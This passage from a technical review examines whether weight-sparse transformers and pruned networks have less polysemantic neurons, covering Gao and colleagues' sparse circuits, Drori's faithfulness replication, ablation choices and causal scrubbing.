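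Random splits may have matched informed ones because the clustering missed the true features, as Kong and colleagues suspect. They argue that having fewer collisions matters more than assigning features exactly. But we would also expect a tie if the extra neurons helped for some reason unrelated to features. The choice of connections still had some effect. When the researchers let the network drop its smallest weights and try new ones during the second phase of training, accuracy improved by a further 4.5% with four original neurons and 0.5% with 16.

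None of the image tests examined what individual neurons respond to. The evidence for less mixing in these tests is the lower cosine similarity, which the split largely guarantees.

### Separating sparsity from width

Shi and colleagues point out that the expansion changes the architecture and the sparsity of the weights at the same time. The last column of the CIFAR-100 table helps to separate the two effects. A dense network with eight neurons scores 57.8%, whereas a four-neuron network split into at least eight sub-neurons scores about 51%. In every row, having fewer weights at equal width lowers accuracy. Sparsity is useful here because it allows more neurons with the same number of weights. Splitting achieves about three quarters of the gain from doubling the number of neurons in the dense network when there are four original neurons, and about a third when there are 32.

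Kong and colleagues tested whether the inputs have to be disjoint with a control that had the same number of sub-neurons and the same number of connections per sub-neuron. They drew each sub-neuron's connections independently, so inputs could overlap and some could be left out.

| Original neurons | Dense | Overlapping inputs | Disjoint inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32.7 | 51.0 | 50.9 |
| 8 | 57.8 | 64.8 | 65.8 |
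| 16 | 69.7 | 71.8 | 72.8 |
| 32 | 76.4 | 76.0 | 77.1 |
| 64 | 78.6 | 78.1 | 78.8 |

In narrow networks, the control with overlapping inputs keeps most of the benefit, with 7 of the 8 points at eight neurons. The researchers take its lower scores as evidence that disjoint inputs work by reducing collisions, but a more likely reason for the remaining gap is that independent draws waste some connections, as explained earlier. A second control fits their account better. It used DropConnect, which draws a new random set of connections at every training step and uses all the weights at test time. This network did slightly worse than the dense one, so random masking during training is not enough to produce the gain.

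Earlier work had found that widening a network improves accuracy even when the number of weights is fixed. Golubeva, Neyshabur and Gur-Ari (2020), in *Are wider nets better given the same number of parameters?*, chose the connections at random before training and kept them fixed. On ImageNet, a standard image network with 11.7 million weights scored 68.0%. Making it almost three times as wide with the same number of weights raised this to 70.7%, close to the 70.9% of a dense network of that width with 90.7 million weights. At four times the original width, the sparse network fell to 70.5%, while the dense one reached 71.9%.

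They saw a gain even in linear networks. With the number of weights fixed at 3,970, widening raised a linear network's accuracy on handwritten digits from about 90% to 92.7%, and a ReLU network's from about 90% to 96.3%. The narrow versions had five hidden neurons for ten digits, so all ten output scores had to be combinations of the same five numbers. Some of Kong and colleagues' image classifiers have even fewer neurons relative to classes, with as few as three for 100 classes. Part of the gain from splitting may come from giving the output layer more numbers to combine, whether or not any single neuron responds to fewer things.

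Golubeva and colleagues propose an explanation that doesn't involve features at all. Very wide networks tend to perform well, and a sparse network may do better the more closely it resembles an infinitely wide one at the start of training. They measure the resemblance with a kernel, a function that describes how similarly a network treats two inputs. For a layer with d inputs and n neurons, in which each connection exists with probability p, the squared distance between the two kernels is approximately

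(1/4d) [ ¼ (1/√p − 1)² + (d/n)(1 − 1/π²) ]

The first term grows as connections become sparser, and the second shrinks as the layer widens. For a fixed number of weights, the best p is about √(np/4d). For a dense layer with eight neurons and 784 inputs, that means spreading the weights over about 160 neurons, with 5% of the possible connections. In their experiments, accuracy peaked at roughly the width where this distance was smallest. This is a correlation, and they present the link as a hypothesis, but it means that better accuracy in a wide sparse network is not by itself a sign of less interference.

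Width alone doesn't reliably make units easier to interpret. *Frivolous Units* (2019) compared image networks of different widths by generating the images that most strongly activate individual units. The narrow and wide networks differed, but neither was consistently more interpretable across layers. Those networks were dense, so the comparison doesn't show how width affects interpretability when connections are sparse.

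### Pruning without more neurons

Pruning allows the opposite comparison, since it makes the weights sparse but keeps the number of neurons the same. In *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, Frankle and Bau (2019) asked whether superfluous weights obscure what units do. They pruned ResNet-50, an image classifier, in steps of 20%. After each step, they reset the surviving weights to their values from early in training and retrained the network so it could learn new representations.

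The study used network dissection to decide whether a unit was interpretable. This method compares the image regions where a unit is most active with regions that people have labelled with concepts such as colours, textures and objects. A unit counts as interpretable if the overlap is more than 5% of the total area the two cover together. As pruning removed weights, the number of interpretable units among the 2,048 in the last group of layers stayed about the same until roughly 17% of the weights remained, then fell along with accuracy.

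This count is only loosely related to polysemanticity. A unit that is active on exactly two separate concepts of equal area overlaps 50% with each, ten times the threshold, so it still counts as interpretable. It may be more telling that nearly 80% of the originally interpretable units were still interpretable after 89% of the weights were removed and the network was trained again almost from the start. About 70% of those units still matched the same concept.

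Later tests on pruned image networks used other measures and also found no general improvement. In *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability*, von Rad and Seuffert (2024) scored each unit of the classifier GoogLeNet by how similar the images that activate it are. The correlation between this score and the share of weights pruned was 0.09. Networks that classified almost at random could also score highly, so the score is a poor guide to whether a unit does anything useful. *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* (2025) found that aggressive pruning merged dissimilar visual patterns even when the networks remained accurate, although moderate pruning seemed to make their attention more like that of humans.

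*Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) is the most careful of these comparisons because it includes a dense network that received the same additional training as the pruned ones. For each of 100 image classes, Zhang selected the 50 most important units in the last block of a vision transformer and measured how well each unit separated that class from other images. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

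| Model | Separation of classes | Spread over classes (lower is more specific) |
|---|---|---|
| Original dense | 0.853 | 3.23 |
| Dense, trained further | 0.773 | 3.40 |
| 70% pruned, trained further | 0.791 | 3.39 |
| 90% pruned, trained further | 0.774 | 3.80 |

Pruning appears to make units less specific than in the original network, but the additional training accounts for that. Compared with a control that accounts for this training, 70% pruning makes units slightly more specific on the first measure. In a second vision transformer, the effect was reversed. The weights became much more modular, dividing more cleanly into groups with few connections between them. So connections can become sparser and more modular while the units stay about as mixed as before.

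Zhang suggests that pruning removes weights from a computation that dense training has already organised, whereas training under a weight limit can organise the computation around that limit. Frankle and Bau's networks fit this idea poorly, because they relearned almost everything after pruning and their units still didn't become more interpretable. But dense training had determined which connections they kept, and they had no extra neurons to move features into. Zhang proposes training the same vision transformer with sparse weights from the start, so that dense training wouldn't determine its connections. A wider version with the same number of weights would also provide extra neurons.

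## Neurons and circuits in weight-sparse transformers

Unlike the pruned image networks, Gao and colleagues' transformers had extra neurons and were trained under a weight limit. After training, the researchers searched each model for the parts that perform simple tasks and examined a few by hand.

### Training with most weights at zero

Most of the models have a design close to GPT-2's, with eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 channels. They contain between 0.9 million and 14.8 million nonzero weights, out of totals from about 7 million to 1.9 billion. The limit on nonzero weights covers the weight matrices, the biases and the embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that represent each token as it enters the network.

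After every update, training keeps the same fraction of weights in each matrix, choosing the largest, and sets the rest to zero. AdamW, a standard training algorithm, updates all the weights, including those that are currently zero. The fraction falls to its target over the first half of training, or over the first 80% in the largest and sparsest models. Models with fewer nonzero weights need larger updates, so Gao and colleagues multiply the learning rate by 1/√L0, where L0 is the number of nonzero weights. In the sparsest models, L0 falls a thousandfold, so this factor grows about 32 times. Without it, reducing the number of nonzero weights gradually brought no benefit. They also tried penalizing a smooth estimate of L0, but the loss was slightly higher at every level of sparsity.

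The weight limit also gives the residual stream special axes, which it ordinarily lacks. Rotating the stream would generally turn sparse matrices into dense ones, so the limit favors features that line up with individual channels. Gao and colleagues also chose a normalization that only rescales the activations. The more usual kind also subtracts their average, which would move a channel away from zero even when nothing had been written to it.

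### Pruning a model down to one task

To compare models, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks in Python. In each task, the model reads some code and chooses between two next tokens. One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Others are to close a list with one bracket or two, to tell a "for" loop from a "while" loop, and to track whether a variable holds a set or a string.

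For each task, the researchers look for a small circuit that can do the task alone. Its nodes are individual neurons, attention channels, and reads and writes of residual channels. Its edges are the nonzero weights between them. To find the circuit, the researchers give every node an adjustable number between −1 and 1. Nodes with positive numbers work normally. They mean-ablate the other nodes, freezing each one's activation at its average over the training data.

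Switching a node on or off is a sudden step with no slope for a training algorithm to follow, so the search uses the slope of a smooth curve instead. It minimizes the task loss plus a penalty for each remaining node, and it keeps the same nodes for every prompt and token position. Afterwards, Gao and colleagues adjust the number of nodes until the task loss reaches a target, usually 0.15. A loss of 0.15 corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct token, while assigning equal probability to the two options would give a loss of 0.69.

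The result of pruning depends on settings such as the size of the penalty, so the researchers run 256 pruning attempts for each combination of model and task. Pruning often leaves the model's probabilities badly calibrated, so they also rescale and shift the pruned model's outputs, though they are unsure whether this correction is justified in general.

### Sixteen times fewer edges

For their main result, Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with a dense one that had about the same pretraining loss, so the two predict ordinary code about equally well. Averaged over the tasks, the sparse model's circuits had roughly one-sixteenth as many edges as the dense model's, and the ratio was similar whatever task loss the researchers required.

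Part of this gap could arise because the search removes nodes, but the reported size is the number of edges. Suppose a circuit has 40 residual channels feeding 40 neurons. In a dense model, every channel connects to every neuron, which makes 1,600 edges. If only one in 16 of these connections exists in a sparse model, the same 80 nodes have 100 edges. The sparse circuit is then 16 times smaller by edge count, although it uses as many neurons. Fewer edges make a circuit easier to read, but they don't show that a task depends on fewer units.

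Drori's *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026), a replication that counts nodes, avoids this problem. Drori trained sparse and dense models on simple English stories and pruned them on three tasks. Removed activations were replaced with zero, because this usually gave much smaller circuits than using their average. In the two tasks that involve matching a pronoun to a name, the sparse models needed fewer nodes than the dense model to reach the same task loss. In the third, deciding whether a sentence ends in a question mark or a full stop, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one, and by a smaller margin. So sparse training tends to concentrate a task in fewer units, though less reliably than the 16-fold figure suggests.

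Gao and colleagues also ran the reverse test, ablating only the circuit and leaving the rest of the model intact, and performance on the task collapsed. The circuits are therefore necessary as well as sufficient, although this alone doesn't show that their nodes behave the same way inside the full model.

### How one model closes a string

The clearest circuit closes a string with the same type of quote, single or double, that opened it. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), which announced the work, describes this circuit as having five residual channels, two neurons and one attention head.

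An attention head lets the model fetch information from earlier tokens. It compares a number at the current token, the query, with a number at each earlier token, the key. It then takes a weighted average of a third set of numbers, the values, with most weight on the tokens whose keys fit the query best. (Heads normally use several numbers for each of these, but this circuit needs only one.)

The circuit works as follows:

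1. The embedding marks an opening single quote in one residual channel and an opening double quote in another.
2. In the first layer of neurons, one neuron reads the single-quote channel and another reads the double-quote channel.
3. Both neurons write to the same two new channels. The "quote detector" becomes positive after either kind of quote. The "quote type classifier" becomes positive after a double quote and negative after a single one.
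4. In a later layer, the attention head uses the quote detector as its key and the type classifier as its value. At the end of the string, the query is always about the same positive number, so the head attends to the opening quote and copies its type.
5. The head writes the type to a fifth channel, whose sign determines which closing quote the model predicts.

This makes nine edges: two into the neurons, four out of them, two into the head and one out of it. Gao and colleagues count 12 nodes because they treat reading from a channel and writing to it as separate nodes.

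They also tested the claim that the query is constant. Fixing it at one value across all the training data raised the loss by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 when they set the query to zero. The fixed value therefore preserves about 82% of the query's contribution. The rest presumably comes from contexts where the query varies.

This circuit is not typical. Gao and colleagues chose three tasks to study by hand because their circuits looked simple. They spent about a day on each task, part of it removing unnecessary nodes that the search had kept. In their comparison of models at the usual target loss, the average circuit has between several hundred and several thousand edges.

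### One feature or two in the same channel

Whether the string circuit has polysemantic units depends on what we count as features. Let s be 1 at an opening single quote and d be 1 at an opening double quote. Ignoring the sizes of the weights, the two channels that the neurons write to contain d + s and d − s, which is the rotated code from the earlier two-feature example. Both channels respond to both features if the features are the single quote and the double quote, but each channel responds to only one if the features are "a string opens here" and "which kind of quote".

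The network gives some support to both lists. Its neurons separate the two kinds of quote, while its attention head first uses the quote's location and then its kind. Counting weights doesn't favor either list, because the total is six in both cases. The circuit uses four weights to write the sum and the difference and two to read them. If each kind of quote had its own channel, the neurons would need two weights to write to the channels, but the key and the value would need four to read them, because each would have to read both channels.

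The fifth channel raises the same problem. Gao and colleagues present it as an example of a monosemantic node and show its activations on text from the whole training distribution. It is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. If the feature is the type of the current string, the channel represents one feature. If "inside a double-quoted string" and "inside a single-quoted string" are two features, they share one dimension as an opposite pair, and each has a capacity of one half. As with heads and tails, sharing is harmless because a string never has both types at once. The example shows that a weight-sparse transformer can have a channel with a clear meaning, but it doesn't show that each feature has a dimension to itself.

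### The same feature in a dense model

Gao and colleagues found a similar quote-type channel in a sparse model trained to imitate a dense one. They connected the two models with "bridges", which translate activations between the models before every attention layer and every layer of neurons. Training rewarded accurate translations, as well as accurate predictions when the computation started in one model and finished in the other.

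They then gave the dense and sparse models a double-quoted string and changed the sparse model's quote-type channel to the value it would have for a single-quoted one. The bridge translated this into a change to the dense model's activations, and the dense model became much more likely to output a single quote. They also changed a channel that tracks whether a line starts with a word such as "if" or "while" and so needs a colon. This had a weaker effect in the expected direction.

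These tests suggest that a feature with its own channel in a sparse model can correspond to a direction in a dense model, but they don't show that the dense model held that feature in superposition. Steering along the direction would work just as well if the dense model stored its features without overlap but rotated away from the axes. The bridges are a preliminary experiment, and a sparse model trained alongside a dense one may learn different features than one trained alone.

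### What the circuits leave open about polysemantic neurons

Gao and colleagues describe circuit size as only a proxy for interpretability. It is a weaker proxy for polysemanticity, because it measures how many nodes one task uses and gives little information about how many other tasks use the same nodes. Suppose 20 tasks need ten nodes each. If no two tasks share a node, the model uses 200 nodes for them. If all the tasks draw on the same 50 nodes, each node serves four tasks on average, but the average circuit still has ten nodes.

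When features in a dense model overlap in many directions, the model needs many neurons to read one feature accurately. Smaller circuits are therefore some evidence of less superposition of this kind. But a circuit can be just as small when two features share a neuron, as in the earlier examples where each unit stores a pair of features.

The necessity test can't detect this sharing either, since removing a shared neuron also ruins performance on the task. The test would be more informative if it also measured the damage to the other 19 tasks. Pruning can also make a shared neuron appear to respond to a single feature, because the prompts for one task may contain only one of the features it responds to.

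For this reason, Gao and colleagues also inspected nodes of the string circuit on text from the whole training distribution. They looked at passages across each node's range of activity, from the lowest 0.1% to the highest. Although this is one of their simplest circuits, only some of the nodes were exactly monosemantic, and others had meanings besides the one they have on the task. The researchers say they picked the string-type channel as a good example and that other nodes are less clean.

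Gao and colleagues still find some concepts spread over nodes that also have other functions, and this is more common in harder tasks. In the circuit that decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two, for example, the embedding of an opening bracket writes to three residual channels, which an attention channel adds up. Their main description of that circuit covers six channels but leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons. Their circuit for tracking a variable's type uses seven attention channels across two heads, and they call it only partially interpretable.

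The paper gives no overall count of monosemantic neurons for either the sparse or the dense models. The closest it comes is showing a small random sample of residual channels, excluding channels that never activate. Gao and colleagues call these "somewhat interpretable" and add that models this small are unlikely to represent very complex concepts. They published the weights, so other researchers could make the count by scoring a random sample of neurons in a sparse model and in a dense model with the same loss, using text from the whole training distribution.

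### Other design choices that may affect the neurons

Besides weight sparsity, these models have another unusual feature, a dense table of token-pair frequencies. The table has about 4.2 million entries, more than four times the number of nonzero weights in the sparsest models. Some neurons may be cleaner because they never had to learn these frequencies, which would be an effect of the table rather than of weight sparsity.

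The attention heads are also small, usually with 16 channels each. Gao and colleagues report anecdotal evidence that small heads seemed more monosemantic. That evidence concerns attention heads, so it wouldn't explain clean neurons such as the two quote detectors.

The training text was simpler than ordinary code. OpenAI's language models generated all of it, and 10 billion of its 35 billion tokens are especially simple and repetitive code. Gao and colleagues hoped the simplicity would make interesting circuits easier to find in small models, but did not test how much it mattered. Some of their smaller experiments used only the especially simple code. If such text contains fewer features, there is less pressure for features to share neurons.

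The rule for avoiding dead neurons probably has the opposite effect. It normally leaves each neuron and attention channel with at least four nonzero weights, so a neuron that needs only one input may keep three irrelevant ones. Gao and colleagues found that the rule raised the loss and had an unclear effect on interpretability. They suspect it makes randomly sampled nodes look less monosemantic by keeping alive neurons that would otherwise have died.

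The double-quote neuron may be an example of this. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, a later paper by Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, shows that the neuron has four nonzero input weights and that the string circuit uses one of them. For three of the four, a short rule could predict where removing the weight would affect the model, although one of these three had almost no effect. No rule worked for the fourth.

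If the dense models had the same table, small heads, text and limit on activations, these choices could not explain the difference between sparse and dense models, unless they helped the sparse models more. But Gao and colleagues caution that settings varied between experiments and that numbers from different plots are hard to compare. Training on more text improved the models' predictions but generally made their circuits larger, so a model can look simpler partly because it has learned less.

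### Sparse weights and sparse activations

The confound most relevant to the question is the limit on activations, which allows about one in four to be nonzero. This limit applies when a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream, but not to the stream itself.

Gao and colleagues varied the number of nonzero weights, the total number of weights and the activation limit one at a time. Too strict an activation limit worsened the trade-off between pretraining loss and circuit size. They conclude that weight sparsity lets a model have more active units at once "without collapsing into polysemantic features". This would be an important advantage, since a limit on weights could partly replace a strict limit on activations. However, they base this conclusion on plots of loss and circuit size, which don't directly show whether the features were polysemantic.

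The entries of the residual stream are rarely exactly zero, so Gao and colleagues measured its sparsity by kurtosis, which is high when a channel is usually near zero and occasionally far from it. Kurtosis in the final residual stream rose as they reduced the number of nonzero weights, and also as they increased the total number of weights. It grew about sevenfold between the extremes of their models, if their logarithmic scale uses natural logarithms.

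High kurtosis is consistent with each channel carrying one rare feature, but also with rare features sharing a channel. Suppose a channel is 1 when its only feature is present and 0 otherwise, and the feature appears in 2% of inputs. The kurtosis is 48. If the channel instead stores two independent features as +1 and −1, each present in 1% of inputs, the kurtosis is about 50. High kurtosis therefore rules out channels that mix many common features, but it can't distinguish a channel with one rare feature from a channel with two rarer ones.

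Limiting activations made neurons much cleaner in Korznikov and colleagues' children's-story model, which had no limit on weights. But only about one neuron in a thousand was active at a time in that model, so Gao and colleagues' milder limit of a quarter is unlikely to have the same effect alone. Korznikov and colleagues released 35 models with different widths and limits, including one in which a quarter of the neurons in each layer (64 of 256) can be active. They scored the neurons of only one of their activation-limited models, the one with the strict limit. Scoring the milder one would show how much a limit of a quarter achieves without sparse weights.

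Their scoring method could also miss a neuron's second, weaker meaning, because the descriptions are based on the passages that activate the neuron most and the test also favours passages with strong activity.

Limiting which parts of a network are active may also help. Gao and colleagues suggest combining sparse weights with a mixture of experts. The model would use only some of its nonzero weights at a time, so it could have more of them without sharing computations. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) found less polysemanticity in existing mixture-of-experts models than in dense ones, especially when the models used a small share of their experts for each token. In one comparison, a mixture-of-experts model with about 1 billion active weights had less superposition than a dense model with 7 billion. The models also differ in other ways, and their weights are not sparse, so these comparisons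 don't test the combination that Gao and colleagues propose.

### How many individual weights have a clear role

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's study of individual weights is the largest extension so far. For each weight they removed from the neuron layers, a language model wrote a short rule describing where the predictions changed, such as "the current token is a digit".

To test a rule, the researchers put the weight back only where the rule applied. This had to recover at least 75% of the performance lost when the weight was removed, and putting the weight back everywhere else had to recover no more than 25%. The rule could apply to at most half of the text, since a rule that always applied would pass without explaining anything. They repeated the test on ten further samples of text and counted a weight only if its average score was reliably high.

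| Model | Weights | Pass on the original text | Pass reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, Python | sparse | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, stories | sparse | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Drori, stories | dense | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, general text | dense | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only nonzero weights, so the sparse models' zero weights don't raise their percentages. Drori's two models are the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training text, and the percentage is about six times as high in the sparse one. The percentages depended a good deal on which language model wrote the rules, but the order of the four models being compared stayed the same with each of the four language models that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tried.

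About 85% of the nonzero weights in Gao and colleagues' model did not pass the test. Some may still have a simple role that the rules could not describe, because the rules could refer only to nearby tokens and not, for example, to whether a word names a person. Others have effects too small to measure well.

These results support the claim that sparse training gives the parts of a network clearer roles. They are weaker evidence about polysemantic neurons, because a neuron could have four input weights with one clear role each and still respond to four unrelated things. Several weights with unclear roles can also combine to make a neuron respond to only one thing.

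All of these tests used small models. A November 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues still lists keeping weight-sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights as an open problem. Larger models would be a harder test of whether features get their own units, because they learn more features and must fit them into the same limited connections.

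## Whether pruned circuits show what units do in the whole model

The two neurons and two attention channels central to the string-closing circuit have 41 edges to the rest of the model. Gao and colleagues see this low total as a good sign, because units with few edges should be easier to trace. But the circuit uses only nine of those edges. A unit that responds to several things in the full model can look monosemantic in a circuit because pruning has removed everything else that affects it.

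Drori's replication, *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, looked for such differences in one dense and three weight-sparse transformers, each with two layers. The sparse models had smaller circuits, clearly on two tasks and weakly on the third, but the comparison was slightly uneven because they had between 0.5 and 1.3 million nonzero weights and the dense model had 1.4 million. The circuits Drori examined looked interpretable, but several were unfaithful, meaning they did not work the way the full model does.

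### A circuit for a nonsense task

In one task, the model completes prompts such as "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" or "she". Drori changed the correct answers to "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. With the original answers, a circuit of about 10 nodes reached a similar loss.

The nonsense task needed more nodes, which is somewhat reassuring, but 30 is still very few. In a model with 20,000 nodes, the search can choose 30 of them in more than 10⁹⁶ ways, while the ten names used in the prompts can be divided into two groups in only 1,024 ways. Finding a small circuit that sorts the names correctly is therefore weak evidence that the full model sorts them in the same way. Drori also cites earlier work in which similar methods found well-performing subnetworks inside vision models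 with random weights.

Part of the nonsense circuit may still reflect what its units do in the whole model. The model distinguishes male names from female ones, so pruning only had to create the link from gender to the wrong words.

### Nodes that change their meaning

Drori also compared the activations of individual nodes before and after pruning. In the full model, one node was positive on male names and close to zero on all other tokens. In the pruned model, it was negative on female names and close to zero elsewhere.

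Someone who looked only at a pruned circuit could give a node the wrong label. Suppose the node has two inputs, one that adds 1 for any name and another that subtracts 1 for a female name. The node is then 1 for male names and 0 for female ones. If pruning removes the first input, the node becomes 0 for male names and −1 for female ones. It separates the two groups equally well either way, but the circuit alone would lead to the wrong label.

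Two other nodes that look monosemantic in their circuits changed more between the pruned and full models. One appeared to classify sentences as questions in the pruned model, but its activation at the end of a sentence in the full model did not indicate whether the sentence was a question. The other tracked the gender of the first name in a prompt after pruning, but its activation on the last token in the full model did not depend on that name.

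Pruning can also change where a head attends. In the full model, one head attends from the last token mainly to the name. The pronoun circuit includes none of this head's queries or keys, so in the pruned model the head attends equally to every token. The circuit still works because the remaining value channels respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other tokens. In the full model, the head presumably has to attend mainly to the name because its other value channels would otherwise bring in information from all the other tokens.

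### The right answers from the wrong rule

Another task uses prompts such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", where the next word should be "him". Drori pruned a model using only prompts in which the two names had opposite genders. On these prompts, a circuit can succeed either by choosing the pronoun that matches the first name's gender, which is the correct rule, or by choosing the pronoun opposite to the second name's gender.

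Prompts with two names of the same gender distinguish the rules. The full model was right on 81% of these prompts and 89% of opposite-gender prompts, so it must mostly use the correct rule. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different random starts, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender prompts, as the wrong rule would.

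Both rules gave the same answers on the pruning prompts, so more varied prompts might have prevented this failure. The full model may also contain the wrong rule as a weak influence that other parts normally override. In that case, the circuit would be a real part of the model, but studying it alone would be misleading.

A common measure of faithfulness would catch the nonsense circuit but miss this one. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines it as

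(circuit's score − score with every node ablated) / (full model's score − score with every node ablated)

A value of 1 means the circuit performs as well as the full model. The nonsense circuit would score far from 1, because the full model presumably almost never gives the nonsense answers. But a circuit with the wrong gender rule can score close to 1 on opposite-gender prompts.

### How normalization makes circuits smaller

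Before predicting a token, the model divides the residual stream by its overall size. Pruning removes most of what the layers add to the stream, so the stream is smaller and the division amplifies what is left.

For example, suppose that ten nodes each add 1 in favour of the correct answer and the stream has size 2. After the division, the correct answer has a strength of 10/2 = 5. If pruning keeps only two of these nodes and the size of the stream falls to 0.4, the strength is still 2/0.4 = 5, so two nodes appear to produce an effect that takes all ten in the whole model.

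Drori prevented this by recording the divisors in the full model and using them in the pruned one. In the example, the two nodes would then have a strength of only 1. Freezing the divisors led to much larger circuits at the same loss, so part of the original circuits' small size came from the rescaling. But freezing didn't reliably make circuits more faithful. With frozen divisors, circuits handled same-gender prompts better in a model with 3,072 residual channels but worse in one with 1,024. Drori had tuned the pruning settings once for each model and task, so this difference may partly reflect lucky or unlucky settings.

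The same could happen in Gao and colleagues' transformers, where rescaling the pruned model's outputs can also amplify a weak signal.

### Zero ablation and mean ablation

Drori's use of zero ablation also kept the circuits small. With mean ablation, which Gao and colleagues used, the circuit for matching pronouns to names needed about 100 nodes.

Normalization is one likely explanation. Nodes fixed at their averages still write to the residual stream, so the stream shrinks less and normalization amplifies the circuit less. Those averages can also bias the output toward one answer, so the circuit may need extra nodes to compensate.

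Zero ablation can also raise a circuit's accuracy by removing parts that interfere with it. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) describes a set of attention heads that preserved much of a language model's accuracy when the other heads were set to zero. But removing this set from the full model did much less damage than removing the heads in the circuit under study. The paper concludes that high accuracy under zero ablation may reflect redundancy or the removal of interfering heads.

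Zero ablation doesn't always give smaller circuits than mean ablation. A commenter on Drori's post was surprised that it did there, having generally found the opposite. That could happen when a model relies on nodes that are nearly always active, since mean ablation keeps their usual contribution and zero ablation removes it. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability*, chose the constants that minimize the ablated model's loss, and found smaller circuits with lower loss than earlier ablation methods gave. The number of nodes in a circuit therefore depends partly on what replaces the ablated ones.

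The kind of ablation may affect comparisons between models or methods less than it affects the circuit sizes themselves. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) tested a way of splitting a single GPT-2 weight matrix into simpler parts. Circuits found with this method needed fewer edges than those of rival methods under either kind of ablation. Gao and colleagues and Drori also used different kinds of ablation, and both studies found an advantage for sparse models over dense ones.

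### Causal scrubbing

A stricter test is causal scrubbing. Barez and colleagues describe it as replacing a model's activations with those from other inputs that should be equivalent if the explanation is right, then checking whether the behaviour stays the same. Gao and colleagues give two conditions for a circuit to pass:

1. If two activations of a node supposedly mean the same thing, swapping them must not affect performance. For example, the value of the quote-type channel in one double-quoted string should work just as well in another.
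2. If a node is supposedly irrelevant, replacing its activation with its value on any other training text must not affect performance.

Mean ablation is a weaker version of the second condition. Suppose an excluded neuron pushes with strength 3 towards a double quote on half of all text and towards a single quote on the other half. Its average effect is zero, so mean ablation removes its influence. But if the circuit favours the correct quote with a strength of only 2, the neuron's actual value could reverse the prediction when it pushes towards the wrong quote.

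Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't fully meet the conditions. In early experiments, the second condition alone was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation. They tested the first condition by restricting each node to two values. Many circuits still worked, but the results were noisy, and sparser weights generally worsened performance under this restriction. So smaller circuits did not always have simpler nodes. A node can fail this test without being polysemantic. For example, one node in the bracket-counting circuit takes three values, for text outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list.

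They defend mean ablation by arguing that unnatural activations should harm performance much more often than they help. That is plausible for randomly chosen nodes, but pruning searches for the set of nodes that performs best, so it can find the cases where unnatural activations help.

They also preferred mean ablation to activation patching, which replaces a node's activation with its value on a paired prompt. Patching gave better scores but missed parts of the computation. For example, if both prompts use the same variable name, patching can't identify the nodes that copy the name.

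Their other safeguard, the necessity test, makes it unlikely that the circuits are wholly spurious, but it doesn't show whether they lack important nodes. Drori checked for missing nodes by finding the 20 or so whose removal did the most damage, and every circuit examined lacked many of them. Drori didn't consider this conclusive, because many of the missing nodes were active on most text and may only keep other activations in their normal range.

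### Choosing the worst nodes to remove

Another commenter on Drori's post explained how removing many nodes at once can mislead. Suppose one node adds 3 in favour of "she" and another subtracts 3. Removing both changes nothing, so both look irrelevant, although removing either one alone would change the prediction. A search can use such cancellations to get almost any result from a few nodes.

The commenter proposed removing only some of the excluded nodes, chosen at random or by an adversary that tries to maximize the loss. A faithful circuit should still work whichever excluded nodes remain. The adversary must choose one set of nodes for a whole batch of text, so that it can't exploit random noise in each input.

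In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) tried this on a dense model with 67 million parameters. They divided its weight matrices into simple parts and looked for the parts that predict "her" after "The princess lost". The full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The table shows the probability when they kept only the 6 parts found without an adversary, or only the 150 parts found with one.

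| Parts kept | All others removed | Others reduced at random | Others reduced by an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six parts look like a complete explanation under random ablation, but not when the adversary chooses what to remove. Random ablation may therefore be too weak a test of small circuits. The six parts also do better than the full model, which is a warning sign because pruning may have removed parts that support other predictions.

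It is unclear how strict the test should be. Braun and colleagues point out that a strong enough adversary can use interference from unused parts to break even a valid explanation. Their own division of the whole model withstood about 20 steps of adversarial search but failed badly at 160.

### Evidence from unpruned models

Drori concludes that these results are evidence against the pruning method but little evidence about sparse training itself. The evidence supports this narrower conclusion. Drori reports no faithfulness tests on the dense model, whose circuits could be equally misleading. Drori also believes mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits. The changed nodes are individual examples, so they don't show how often nodes change meaning.

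Still, the 16-fold difference in circuit size came from a similar pruning method, and Drori suggests measuring it again with a more faithful one. Until someone does, the difference is weak evidence about what units do in the full model. A node's activations in a pruned circuit are not enough to show that the node is monosemantic.

Some other evidence is stronger because it comes from unpruned models. Gao and colleagues used their bracket-counting circuit to predict mistakes in the full model. The circuit estimates how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal from opening brackets over all the text so far. A long nested list should lower the average, and the full model failed to close such lists correctly, as predicted. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment also caused it to close a simple list as if it were nested. Similarly capable dense models also failed on long nested lists,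 so that mistake is not specific to this circuit. But in the sparse model, the mistake closely followed the activation of the channel that the circuit uses for nesting depth. This is good evidence that the channel tracks depth in the full model, though it could have other uses.

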